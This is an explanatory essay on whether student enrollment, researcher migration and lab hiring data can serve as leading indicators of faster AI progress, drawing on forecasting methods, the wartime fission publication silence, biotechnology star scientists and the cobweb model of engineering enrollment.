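# Enrollment, migration and hiring data as early signs of faster AI progress

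## How to tell whether a signal leads or lags

A human-capital signal is a measured change in where people study, work or move, used as evidence about a technology. The idea borrows from business-cycle research, where economists since the 1930s have tracked series such as new orders, building permits and share prices in the hope of predicting recessions. Similarly, students, researchers and employers may react early to faster progress in artificial intelligence (AI), and their reactions leave records that anyone can count. Forecasters and governments have reason to want these records because the companies that build the most capable AI systems do much of their work in private.

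Four kinds of data are obvious candidates for an early signal. Enrollment counts show how many students choose computer science and related fields. Migration data show researchers moving between countries, or from universities into companies. Job postings and headcounts show the pace of hiring at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Regional labor statistics show jobs and wages in the places where a technology's employers cluster, especially Silicon Valley.

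These data could carry information partly because insiders know things that outsiders don't, and partly because people often give up a lot to change careers. A professor who gives up tenure to join a company has risked far more on her opinion than someone who answers a survey. Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2021), in *Information dispersion across employees and stock returns*, provide some direct evidence for the insider argument. They took job histories from the CVs of public companies' employees and found that ordinary employees joining and leaving predicted abnormal stock returns. An earlier version, Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2018), in *Employees and stock returns*, traced the effect to scientists, engineers and middle managers. More departures predicted higher operating expenses and lower earnings per share, which equity analysts repeatedly failed to forecast.

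That result concerns single firms, though, and an engineer may well know whether her employer's next product works. Inferring the pace of a whole field from researchers' moves is a further step. The argument also fits some of the four signals better than others. A senior researcher choosing between labs may have seen unpublished results, while an eighteen-year-old choosing a major has mostly seen the news and perhaps salary data. And the sacrifice that makes a move credible also delays it, since people put off such decisions until they feel fairly sure.

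### Leading what?

A series leads or lags only relative to another series, which statisticians call the reference series. AI has at least three possible reference series, which people routinely confuse. AI acceleration is a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. If models improve at the same fast pace for five years, progress has not accelerated. A technology boom is a rapid rise in investment and employment around a technology, which may or may not match technical progress. Diffusion is the spread of the technology's use across firms, occupations and places.

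In a hypothetical case, a research advance doubles the pace of AI improvement in 2030. Investors notice, and the resulting investment boom causes lab job postings to jump in 2031. Banks and hospitals put the new systems to wide use in 2034. The jump in postings lags the acceleration by a year, coincides with the boom and leads diffusion by three years. In this case, AI hiring is a leading indicator of diffusion but not of acceleration. If the investors had been wrong in 2031, the same jump would have occurred without any acceleration. Students respond to current wages but graduate years later (economists call the resulting overshoot a cobweb), so a rise in enrollment can lag the boom and still lead the supply of graduates.

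Business-cycle statisticians have put numbers on these words. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes leading indicators for its members' economies. In its manual, Gyomai and Guidetti (2012), in *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, classify each series by its median lead at turning points:

- A coincident indicator turns within about two months of the reference series, before or after.
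- A leading indicator turns more than two months ahead. Leads of up to eight months count as shorter or medium, anything beyond as longer.
- A lagging indicator turns more than two months behind.

The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* lists US housing permits and stock prices as leading indicators, employment and production as coincident, and the average duration of unemployment as lagging. The Conference Board, a business research group that took over the official US indexes in 1995, can classify indicators this way because a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research dates the peaks and troughs of the US economy. No comparable committee dates the accelerations of AI, so anyone who says that a signal leads AI progress has to choose a measure of progress first, and whether the signal leads may depend on that choice.

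### Three tests for a lead

The oldest test compares turning points. The analyst removes seasonal swings and the long-term trend, marks the remaining peaks and troughs, pairs each turn in the signal with the nearest turn in the reference series, and counts the months between them. The median gives the typical lead, and the standard deviation shows how reliable it is. The OECD looks for average leads of six to nine months with little variation. In practice, leads can vary widely. By the Conference Board's count, the US leading index turned down eight to 20 months before recessions and turned up one to ten months before recoveries. The OECD also requires an economic reason for the lead, because a search through enough series will always find one that happened to move first.

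A second approach uses every observation instead of only the turning points. The analyst computes the correlation between the reference series and the signal from some number of months earlier, repeats this for each number of months, and looks for the highest value. If the correlation peaks at nine months, that is the estimated lead. Gyomai and Guidetti use this as a cross-check, since the two approaches ought to give similar estimates. Shared trends can make the result misleading, because two series that both climb steadily will correlate at almost any lag, and nearly everything to do with AI has climbed.

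Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, sets a stiffer test. Most series are sluggish, so the best cheap guess about next year is usually this year. The question is whether the signal adds anything to that guess. In a regression:

$$y_t = a + b_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + b_p y_{t-p} + c_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + c_q x_{t-q} + u_t$$

In words, today's *y* equals a constant, plus a weighted sum of its own past values, plus a weighted sum of past values of *x* (with weights *c*), plus an error *u*. The analyst uses a standard F-test to check whether the *c* weights are jointly distinguishable from zero. If they are, *x* "Granger-causes" *y*. When *y* is investment in AI and *x* is lab job postings, a positive result means that past postings improve a prediction of this year's investment even after accounting for past investment.

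Job postings can predict investment without causing it. Cheaper computing, for example, might raise postings within months and investment a year later. Postings would then predict investment, but removing them would not change it. Expectations produce the same pattern. Engstrom and Sharpe (2022), writing for the Federal Reserve, found that a gap between expected and current short-term interest rates helps to predict recessions, GDP growth and stock returns. Their explanation is that the gap reflects what investors expect the Fed to do over the next year and a half. Investors can correctly expect a downturn without causing it. A forecaster can use such a signal as long as the relationship holds, but a government that hopes to change the pace of AI by moving researchers needs the relationship to be causal.

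### False alarms, missed turns and too few booms

An indicator can fail by signaling a turn that never comes or by giving no signal before one that does. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Under an old rule of thumb, three straight monthly falls in the US leading index signal a recession. The Conference Board's table for 1959 to 1999 lists thirteen such runs outside recessions. Four were false alarms (1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995), and two more began only as the recession did. Requiring four straight falls removes two of the false alarms, but it also removes every warning before the recessions that followed the peaks of January 1980 and July 1981. A forecaster needs both error rates because how far a signal should shift a forecast depends on how much more likely the signal is when a turn is coming than when one is not.

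Those rates are based on only six recessions, and technology booms are even rarer. Suppose an analyst studies four booms and finds a series that moved first every time. If leading and lagging were equally likely and the booms were independent, this would happen by chance one time in sixteen. If she tried twenty unrelated series before settling on this one, she should expect at least one perfect record by chance.

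In the bond market, for example, analysts treat an inverted yield curve, in which short-term interest rates are higher than long-term ones, as a recession warning. Some treat the curve's return to normal as a second, more urgent warning. BMO Economics, a bank's research group, found that this second signal had worked in each of the last three downturns it counted, but that its success rate over the whole record was 30%.

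Annual data make the shortage of observations worse. Twenty-five years of enrollment figures give 25 observations, and a Granger regression with two lags of each variable loses the first two and has to estimate five coefficients from the other 23. Annual data also cannot distinguish a three-month lead from a three-month lag, which is the distinction the OECD's categories draw.

### What happened to well-known indicators

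Everything so far assumes that a relation found in the past will hold in the future. The best-known check on that assumption is Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*. They collected up to 43 variables for each of seven rich economies from 1959 to 1999, most of them asset prices such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. They then imitated real forecasting. For each quarter they estimated the equation with earlier data only, made a forecast, moved forward a quarter and repeated. Their yardstick is the relative mean squared error:

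$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\text{average squared error of the forecast that uses the indicator}}{\text{average squared error of the forecast from } y\text{'s own past}}$$

Below one, the indicator helps. Above one, the forecaster would have done better to ignore it.

The most famous indicator in the set was the US term spread, the long-term interest rate minus the short-term one. For 1971 to 1984, forecasts of GDP growth a year ahead that used the spread had 0.48 times the squared error of forecasts based only on past growth. For 1985 to 1999, they had 2.51 times the squared error. Anyone who adopted the spread because of its early record would then have forecast growth far less accurately than someone who looked only at past growth.

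This was common. Of 211 asset-price forecasts of output, 10% beat the benchmark in both periods, 21% in the first only, 16% in the second only, and 53% in neither. If success in one period had been unrelated to success in the other, about 8% would have beaten it in both, so a good record was almost useless as a guide to later performance. Stock and Watson also simulated relations that were stable by construction. Scores changed much less between periods in those simulations than in the actual data, so bad luck alone doesn't explain the pattern.

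The finding is a particular problem for Granger tests. Of all their predictors of output, 44% passed the test on the full sample, but only 12% beat the benchmark in both periods at a two-quarter horizon. Indicators that passed the test were no more likely to do so. Nearly two decades later, Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, still described such instabilities as widespread in economic series.

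Leading indicators recently gave a false signal of a US recession. In December 2022, Ozyildirim (2022) wrote in the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* that a recession would begin around the end of that year or early in 2023. The yield curve had been inverted since July 2022 on one common measure, according to NBC Los Angeles. But 2023 was a boom year, as Econlib's *Lessons from a non recession* pointed out after 589 days of inversion. The Conference Board dropped its recession signal in early 2024, according to its statement quoted in The Capital Spectator's *The US Leading Economic Index Takes One For The Team*.

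An indicator may become less reliable because people watch it. Campbell Harvey, who did early research on the yield curve in the 1980s, argued in WAMC's *Are we saying goodbye to the flawless record of this recession predictor?* (2024) that when the curve inverts, companies cut investment and manage their risks, which makes a serious recession less likely. Something similar could happen with lab hiring. If rivals, investors and regulators start to treat careers pages as a sign of technical progress, a lab has reason to advertise posts it will never fill, or to fill important ones without advertising.

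Published track records can also make an indicator look better than it was. Haver Analytics notes that 40% of the series in the leading index of the 1980s and 1990s are no longer in it. Critics suspect that the people who maintain such indexes replace series that turned out to predict badly. The economist Philip Klein replies in the Conference Board's handbook that most changes came from better data or from series that had ceased to exist. Even if he is right, nobody was using today's index in the 1970s, so its performance in that decade's recessions shows only how well it fits past data.

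Stock and Watson found that averaging many weak forecasts, after discarding the highest and lowest, usually beat the benchmark even though the individual forecasts were unstable. For US industrial production two years ahead, the combined asset-price forecast scored 0.55 in the first period and 0.90 in the second. For US GDP a year ahead, however, it scored 1.01 in the second period, slightly worse than the benchmark. The overall result is still a reason to read enrollment, migration, hiring and regional jobs data together rather than rely on whichever one did best in the last boom.

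### When the figures arrive

A signal can lead in principle and still be useless, because the data come out too late. The delay between an event and the release of the figures that record it is the publication lag. To this the user must add the time it takes to be sure that a turn is real:

$$\text{usable lead} = \text{true lead} - \text{publication lag} - \text{time to confirm}$$

Suppose graduate enrollment turns 18 months before a technology starts spreading faster. The enrollment figures take a year to appear, and a cautious analyst waits another year for a second set, so she confirms the turn six months after the faster spread has begun.

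Early figures are less accurate than later ones. The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrollment records from US colleges, releases preliminary fall numbers in October. In 2024 those numbers covered half of all institutions and showed a 5% fall in first-year students. In January, National Student Clearinghouse (2025) announced that its method had mislabeled some freshmen as dual-enrolled, a category for high-school students taking college courses. The final count showed a 5.5% rise, according to Times Higher Education's *Biggest post-Covid college enrolment leap in corrected US data* (2025), so a forecaster who relied on the October figures had the direction wrong. The Clearinghouse has since changed its method, but National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) still labels its estimates as subject to revision, including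 a double-digit fall in computer science that will stay provisional until January 2027.

Smaller corrections are routine. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) projected a drop of about 13% in new physics and astronomy graduate students for fall 2025, then put the drop in physics alone at 7 to 9% once departments had begun to report. Reference series are revised too. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) shows that an annual revision lowered estimated US industrial growth since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points. The OECD's indicators are also revised often, but Nilsson and Guidetti found in *Current Period Performance of OECD Composite Leading Indicators* that the revisions were mostly small and had no bias in either direction.

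Graduate enrollment data come out more slowly. The Council of Graduate Schools (2025) published its full survey of fall 2024 about a year after the students arrived. For its quicker *Fall 2025 Graduate Applications and Enrollment Preliminary Data*, the council sent a questionnaire to 346 institutions in October 2025, and 34% replied. Quinn's (2026) *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder, released its fall 2025 graduate survey in mid-November 2026.

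That survey also shows how easily changes with other causes can be mistaken for a technology signal. New full-time enrollment in science, engineering and health fell about 10%, but the number of temporary visa holders starting full-time master's degrees fell 32.5%, in a period of deportations and visa restrictions. Much of the drop tracks immigration policy. Definitions also change from year to year. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* restates the 2023 figures to make them comparable with 2024, after a review of which institutions qualified. Our World in Data's public series, *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), counts any posting that lists an AI skill, and the company that supplies the data updates the list of skills every year.

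For migration, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *International S&E graduate students on visas enrolled in U.S. higher education institutions* (2026) draws on government visa records. Researchers also use online professional profiles, where people list their employers, and the affiliations that authors give on conference papers.

| Source | Signal | Frequency | Publication lag | Main weakness |
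|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own job postings | Frontier-lab hiring | Daily | Almost none, for anyone who collects them | A posting is a plan to hire, and may lapse |
| AI share of all postings (Our World in Data) | Hiring across the economy | Yearly | About four months after year's end | The list of AI skills changes every year |
| National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, preliminary | Enrollment | Yearly, October | About two months into the term | Incomplete coverage, later revision |
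| National Student Clearinghouse, final | Enrollment | Yearly, January | About five months | Arrives after the academic year is half over |
| Council of Graduate Schools, full survey | Graduate enrollment | Yearly | About a year | Too late for most forecasts |
| NSF graduate survey | Graduate enrollment, foreign students | Yearly | About a year | Visa policy and eligibility rules move the totals |
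| Student-visa records (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics) | Migration | Yearly tabulation | Months | Leaves out graduates on work permits |
| Professional profiles | Migration, headcount | Continuous | Weeks to months, as people update late | Uneven coverage by country and occupation |
| Conference authorship | Migration, moves into companies | Yearly for each conference | Several months from submission to publication | Misses people who stop publishing |

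Measuring an earlier step in the same process can reduce the lag. Students apply many months before they appear in enrollment counts, and Quinn notes that by November 2026 international first-year applicants through the Common App, a shared US application form, were already 9% ahead of the previous year. But some applicants never enroll, and the earlier the step, the more people it includes who will later change their minds.

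By the Conference Board's standards, no quarterly series is prompt enough to serve as a cyclical indicator, which would rule out every enrollment figure in the table. Job postings from the frontier labs are easily prompt enough, but the labs are so young that their postings cover only one boom. Some enrollment series cover several booms, but they arrive late.

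## Scientists who moved first: nuclear fission and biotechnology

Nuclear fission and biotechnology each began with so few scientists that an outsider could follow them by name. Where they worked and whether they published offered clues years before the public saw a bomb or a drug. Enrollment tables and job postings would have shown almost nothing at that stage.

### The physicists stop publishing

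In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wanted colleagues outside the dictatorships to keep such results secret. He nearly succeeded in spring 1939, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history that draws on the physicists' letters and later interviews. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University asked the *Physical Review* to hold off publishing its papers.

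Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused because they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. On April 22 *Nature* published their estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. This ordinary journal article, which anyone could read, prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

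Scientists later stopped publishing on fission, in two stages. Those in Britain, France and Germany stopped after war broke out in September 1939, but the Americans carried on for another nine months. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, but had not seen its relevance to bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it, and within a few weeks the censorship was complete. His group let the harmless papers through and held back the rest, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates.

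The US government was not involved in this silence. Its uranium committee was nearly inactive, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings had suggested that the physicists censor themselves. The American silence therefore began before any American project to build a bomb, and in 1940 it showed only that some well-informed people were worried.

### What Flyorov inferred

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. By early 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Soviet air force. Looking through foreign journals, he noticed that American, British and German physicists had stopped publishing on fission, although work in other areas of physics still appeared. He concluded that all three countries had secret programs, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. The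 Nuclear Museum also lists a letter from that year to Igor Kurchatov, his former superior.

The strong part of his reasoning was the comparison with the rest of physics. Journals publish less in wartime for many reasons, including censorship of anything with military use and physicists leaving their own subjects to work on radar or mines. If papers on every kind of physics had disappeared together, he could have inferred very little from the missing fission papers. A gap in one subject, which had been the most exciting in physics two years earlier, was harder to attribute to the general effects of war.

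Even so, Flyorov was only partly right. American and British silence did hide work that led to a bomb, but the German uranium program never came close to a weapon. Soviet physicists had themselves mostly dropped uranium research after the German invasion of June 1941, and Kurchatov was working on naval mines. An American who applied Flyorov's method to Soviet journals in early 1942 could easily have inferred a Soviet bomb project that did not exist.

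Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that someone was working on fission, but he could not learn from them how to build anything. The most important unpublished result was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson had found this in spring 1940, and George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded Fermi to keep the figure secret. As Weart recounts, German scientists then measured carbon themselves, got it wrong and turned to deuterium, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Soviet scientists also ignored carbon at first.

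Breit's censorship began 62 months before the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. That was about two years before the US Army took over the project and began to spend heavily, and also before the first working reactor, in December 1942. The censorship came after the key discoveries, some of which physicists had made in the spring of 1940. But the usable warning time was much shorter, because it takes time to notice that papers have stopped appearing. Flyorov wrote 22 months after the American papers stopped, 40 months before the bombing.

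Americans also noticed that scientists had gone quiet. In August 1941, four months before the US entered the war, the *New York Times* reported a complaint by the president of the National Association of Science Writers that "no scientist dares discuss what he is doing", especially about uranium-235, the kind of uranium that a bomb needs. *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017), a history of atomic fiction and wartime censorship published in the *New York Review of Science Fiction*, recounts the episode. The novelist Albert Leffingwell, writing as Dana Chambers, used the complaint in a thriller, *The Last Secret*, in which a physicist explains that some 1,600 or 1,700 colleagues are racing the Nazis to release atomic energy. The plot was nonsense, but Leffingwell was right about the race more than a year before Hiroshima.

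### What the letter to Stalin changed

On September 28, 1942, five months after Flyorov's letter to Stalin, the State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium. The timing is loosely consistent with the popular story that Stalin read the letter and started the Soviet bomb project, but the decree doesn't mention Flyorov. The Wilson Center's archive publishes it as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), although the committee was Soviet. The decree called only for a special laboratory, a little separated uranium-235 for experiments and, by April 1, 1943, a report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible at all.

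Stalin also had intelligence reports. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, Soviet spies reported large British and American efforts soon after the German invasion in June 1941, which made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. Even Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a popular account that gives Flyorov full credit for his inference, says that he came back from the front in 1943, as intelligence confirmed the Western work.

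In February 1941, more than a year before Flyorov wrote, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued for military use of atomic energy. Maslov relied on published work by foreign and Soviet physicists, and no bomb project followed. Perhaps the missing papers were more persuasive than the published ones because they suggested that a rival was already at work. But Germany had invaded and spies had reported between the two letters, so the difference can't be credited to Flyorov's evidence alone.

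The most defensible reading is that his letter added to the case already built on intelligence reports, and may have brought the decision forward by some months. The decision was also a small one. The archive's editors, introducing a later letter by Kurchatov, describe a small-scale program prompted by both scientists and spies. Kurchatov, who by then led the work, was pleading with Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, for more support. The Soviet leadership gave the bomb top priority only after Hiroshima, when it no longer had to infer the American work from indirect evidence.

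### The Los Alamos subscribers

During the war, John W. Campbell edited *Astounding Science Fiction*, a magazine popular with physicists. He supposedly inferred that there was a secret atomic project because so many subscribers changed their addresses to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. If true, this would be a remarkable example of a human-capital signal.

The evidence for the story about Campbell's Los Alamos subscribers is poor. In *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a researcher preparing an article on wartime atomic fiction asked for a source, and nobody found one from the war years. The versions also conflict. Some name Los Alamos, others add the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, or the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, and some include a map with pins in it. One poster recalled a 1974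 talk in which Isaac Asimov told the story about newsstand orders, not subscribers. The story is missing from an interview Campbell gave the *New Yorker* in August 1945, when he had good reason to boast. A writer then working on a book about Campbell told the researcher that he thought the story was apocryphal.

Campbell certainly attracted the authorities' attention. In March 1944 he published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium bomb, and within weeks an agent of the Counter-Intelligence Corps visited his office. Campbell had supplied the technical details himself. In a letter of August 1943 he had told Cartmill that researchers had already separated uranium-235 in quantities "measured in pounds", which he called fact and not theory. The people investigators questioned said the story used only public information. The New York Review of Science Fiction's detailed account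 of the investigation, which covers the agents' interviews and Cartmill's letters, does not mention subscribers.

The literal version of the story is almost certainly wrong, because residents of Los Alamos did not receive mail there. Linn's, a stamp collectors' publication, quotes an October 1945 wire report that the laboratory's "invisible population" of 6,000 was served by six post office boxes in Santa Fe. Many science-fiction readers changing their addresses to the same six boxes might have been even more noticeable, so a corrected version is possible. By 1949 magazines were reporting unusually large sales of *Astounding* at Oak Ridge. This supports the claim that bomb workers read it but doesn't show whether Campbell drew any conclusion during the war, so the story is best treated as a legend with a plausible setting.

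There is better evidence that people noticed the move. The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about his colleagues at Princeton, who shipped their equipment to New Mexico from the town's railway station but took care to leave from other stations themselves. When Feynman bought his ticket in Princeton, the man at the station remarked that all the crates must be for him. Newspapers also kept mentioning the huge plants and new towns at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which forced the government to tell its own Office of Censorship about the atomic program in March 1943. Anyone nearby could see that thousands of workers had arrived, but few knew why.

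### Star scientists and the first biotechnology firms

Anecdotes like these can't show how often such signals are right. Biotechnology allows a more systematic test, because it produced hundreds of firms in many places over a short period. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, at two universities near San Francisco, published a method for moving genes between organisms. Three years later Boyer co-founded Genentech to make drugs with it. *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer, 1998) examines why the firms that followed appeared when and where they did.

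Their answer was a small group of scientists they called stars. A star had, by 1990, reported more than 40 genetic sequences or written at least 20 articles reporting them, according to GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences. Only 327 people in the world qualified. They were less than 1% of the authors in GenBank but had written about 17% of the articles. The three economists used the addresses on those articles to work out where each star was active each year.

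They then divided the United States into 183 economic regions and counted the firms that began to use biotechnology in each region in each year from 1976 to 1989, which gives 2,562 observations. Most of these are zeros, so they used a Poisson regression, a method designed for counts. In simplified form:

$$E[\text{new firms}_{r,t}] = \exp(a + b \cdot \text{stars}_{r,t} + c \cdot \text{universities}_{r} + d \cdot \text{venture capital}_{r,t} + \dots)$$

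The left side is the expected number of new firms in region *r* in year *t*. If *b* is positive, each additional active star raises that number by the same factor, *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. A *b* of 0.1 would mean about 10% more new firms per star. The remaining terms covered federal research support and local economic conditions such as employment and wages.

The study uses a single regression to separate the effect of star scientists from that of their surroundings. Stars tend to work at great universities, and venture capitalists tend to set up near both, so any of the three could appear to explain the new firms on its own. The regression can distinguish between them because some excellent universities had few stars, and the number of active stars in a region changed from year to year while the reputation of its universities stayed much the same. Stars still predicted new firms after the study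 adjusted for universities and federal money, which also mattered. Venture capital appeared to have a positive effect only when the regression left out the scientists.

The economists' explanation is that gene splicing was at first hard to learn from a journal. A newcomer usually had to work at the bench beside someone who could already do it, which made the few who could valuable. Many of them preferred to keep their university posts, so firms had to come to them. The advantage was temporary because each cohort of graduate students made the skill more common.

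The result has a serious weakness as evidence for a leading indicator, because the list of stars depends on what scientists had published by 1990, after the firms had appeared. An investor in 1977 would have had to guess which young biologists would become prolific. Some stars also founded firms or worked closely with them, so a star's presence may have given little warning of a new firm. The regression also cannot rule out that an unmeasured factor attracted both scientists and founders to the same regions. The study does establish that the location of a few hundred scientists was a better guide to the location of a new industry than the presence of investors. But its reference series is the founding of firms, which is part of a technology boom and doesn't measure how fast the science was improving.

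### Chemists who had no choice

Unmeasured reasons for moving are less of a problem when scientists don't choose to move. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. Many of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger used this expulsion in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) to estimate how the arrival of scientists affects invention.

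They sorted US patents from 1920 to 1970 into research fields, then compared fields in which at least one émigré chemist had patented with fields in which the only German chemists with patents had not moved to the United States. They measured how much more patenting by US inventors changed after 1933 in the émigré fields than in the others. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that influenced all the fields equally, such as the Depression or the war. They estimated that patenting by US inventors rose 31% in the émigré fields relative to the others.

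Once in America, émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. The three economists therefore predicted the émigrés' fields from the subjects in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have been responding to American opportunities. The analysis using these predicted fields also showed a substantial increase.

Patenting rose slowly because the increase came from new people whom the émigrés attracted into their subjects, and recruits need years to train and to file patents. Inventors already active in these fields did not become more productive. Someone who had recorded the arrivals in the mid-1930s would have had early notice of the increase in patents, and the effect continued after the war.

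The missing papers that Flyorov noticed were a sign of work already under way, which would have continued even if he hadn't noticed. The chemists left because they had lost their posts, so their arrival wasn't evidence of inside knowledge about the future of American chemistry, but it helped cause the increase that it predicted.

The same expulsions brought together many of the physicists of 1939. Szilard had fled the Nazis, and Fermi, whose wife was Jewish, had left Italy because of its race laws. He reached New York barely three weeks before the news of fission. A count of refugee physicists at Columbia that January would have looked impressive, but it would not have been a sign of fission, because none of them had known about it when they left Europe.

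### Clusters that came to nothing

People remember Flyorov and the biotechnology stars because an important technology followed. Judging how reliable the signal is would require a list of every occasion on which scientists moved into a subject or stopped publishing on it, including those after which no important technology followed. No standard list exists, but such failures are easy to find. American, British and Soviet physicists worked on controlled nuclear fusion in secret for much of the 1950s, and their governments had released most of the research by 1958. An observer who reasoned as Flyorov did would have been right that secret programs existed, but more than 60 years later there was still no commercial fusion power station. In 1987, after the discovery of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, physicists rushed into the subject and talked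 of lossless power lines and levitating trains, but the industry that followed has stayed small.

The strength of early clustering as a sign of a future industry depends heavily on how often scientists also cluster in fields that come to nothing. Suppose that 5% of promising research fields eventually produce a large industry, and that scientists cluster early in 80% of those. If they also cluster early in 5% of the fields that fail, seeing a cluster raises the chance of an industry from 5% to 46%. If they cluster in 20% of the failures, the chance rises only to 17%. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a cluster is before a success than before a failure, falls from 16 to 4. Studying famous successes can help estimate the 80%, but not how often scientists cluster in fields that fail.

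The two economic studies solve part of this problem because they include cases in which nothing happened. Zucker, Darby and Brewer included every region of the country, whether or not it had stars or firms, and Moser, Voena and Waldinger used fields without émigrés as a comparison. But biotechnology and chemistry had already succeeded as industries when the economists chose them. Their results can help predict where a successful technology will grow, but are much less useful for predicting whether a new one will succeed.

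### Why a few people could give so much away

The fission signal came early largely because the field was tiny. Weart points out that in early 1939 only Joliot's and Fermi's groups were looking for the neutrons that fission releases, though each man assumed that laboratories everywhere were doing so. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. Breit could remove a whole subject from the journals by writing some letters, and anyone who had followed the subject could see the gap. In a field with thousands of authors, a dozen missing names would be lost in ordinary year-to-year variation.

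Scientists' moves were also informative because the knowledge was in their heads. In the 1970s, a company that wanted to splice genes had few people it could hire. Once a technique is in textbooks, we learn little from a scientist's move, because the employer could have hired someone else.

Finally, the observer had to know which scientists' absence or arrival was significant. Flyorov knew who ought to have been publishing because he had worked on fission himself. Stalin's officials could have counted articles in foreign journals and learned nothing. The man at Princeton station saw the crates but did not know what they were for. AI researchers' moves from universities to companies, or between countries, can provide this kind of early information only while a small number of them know how to do something that the rest of the field does not.

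## Engineering enrollment in the United States since 1948

Engineering students are less likely than researchers to hear of a breakthrough early, but their enrollment record is much longer than the record for fission physicists or gene splicers. In 1948 American engineering schools had 45,600 full-time first-year students. The number fell to about 30,000 in 1950, rose to 78,757 in 1957, and fell again to 51,925 by 1973. By 1982 it had more than doubled, to 115,303.

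The number of young people explains little of this. Engineering enrollment fell in the early 1970s, while the baby boomers were entering college in large numbers. Syverson (1988) assembled the figures up to 1986 in a master's thesis, *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, and found that neither the size of the age group nor the total number of college freshmen had a significant effect.

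Pay explains more of the change in enrollment. When a technology boom raises demand for engineers, employers can't quickly get many more new graduates, because a degree takes four or five years. They bid up starting salaries instead, which attracts more freshmen. Kuehn and Salzman point out that the engineering curriculum is unusually prescribed and firms can't easily replace engineering skills with others, so pay can rise a long way before supply catches up. Enrollment therefore tends to rise after a boom has begun, and the extra graduates arrive about four years later, even if the boom has ended.

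### Freeman's cobweb model

The labor economist Richard Freeman built this delay into a model in a 1971 book. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, simplified the model and applied it to US data from 1948 to 1972. It has two main equations:

$$E_t = a_1 S_t - a_2 A_t + a_3 E_{t-1}$$

$$S_t = -c_0 G_t + c_1 R_t + c_2 D_t$$

In the first equation, the number of engineering freshmen (*E*) rises with engineers' starting salaries (*S*), falls with pay in other professions (*A*), and depends partly on the previous year's number. In the second, starting salaries fall when more engineers graduate (*G*) and rise with national spending on research and development (*R*) and with the output of durable goods such as cars and machinery (*D*). Freshmen graduate about four years later, so high pay produces a large class that lowers pay when it graduates,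 and the lower pay then produces a small class. On a chart of wages against numbers, the path winds inwards like a spider's web.

A simplified example shows the overshoot. Suppose the wage is *W* = 120 − *N*, where *N* is the number of graduates, and *N* = 12 + 0.8 × the wage one cohort earlier. This market is in equilibrium at *N* = 60 and *W* = 60. A boom then raises demand, so that *W* = 138 − *N*. The students already in school enrolled at the old wage, so only 60 graduate, and their wage jumps to 78.

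| Cohort | Wage when it enrolled | Graduates | Wage when it graduated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In school when demand rose | 60 | 60 | 78 |
| Next | 78 | 74.4 | 63.6 |
| Next | 63.6 | 62.9 | 75.1 |
| Next | 75.1 | 72.1 | 65.9 |
| Eventually | 70 | 68 | 70 |

The largest class is the first one that could react to the boom. Its members enrolled when engineers earned 78 and graduated when the wage was 63.6, about 18% less, although demand had not fallen. If the boom had ended before they graduated, they would have earned even less.

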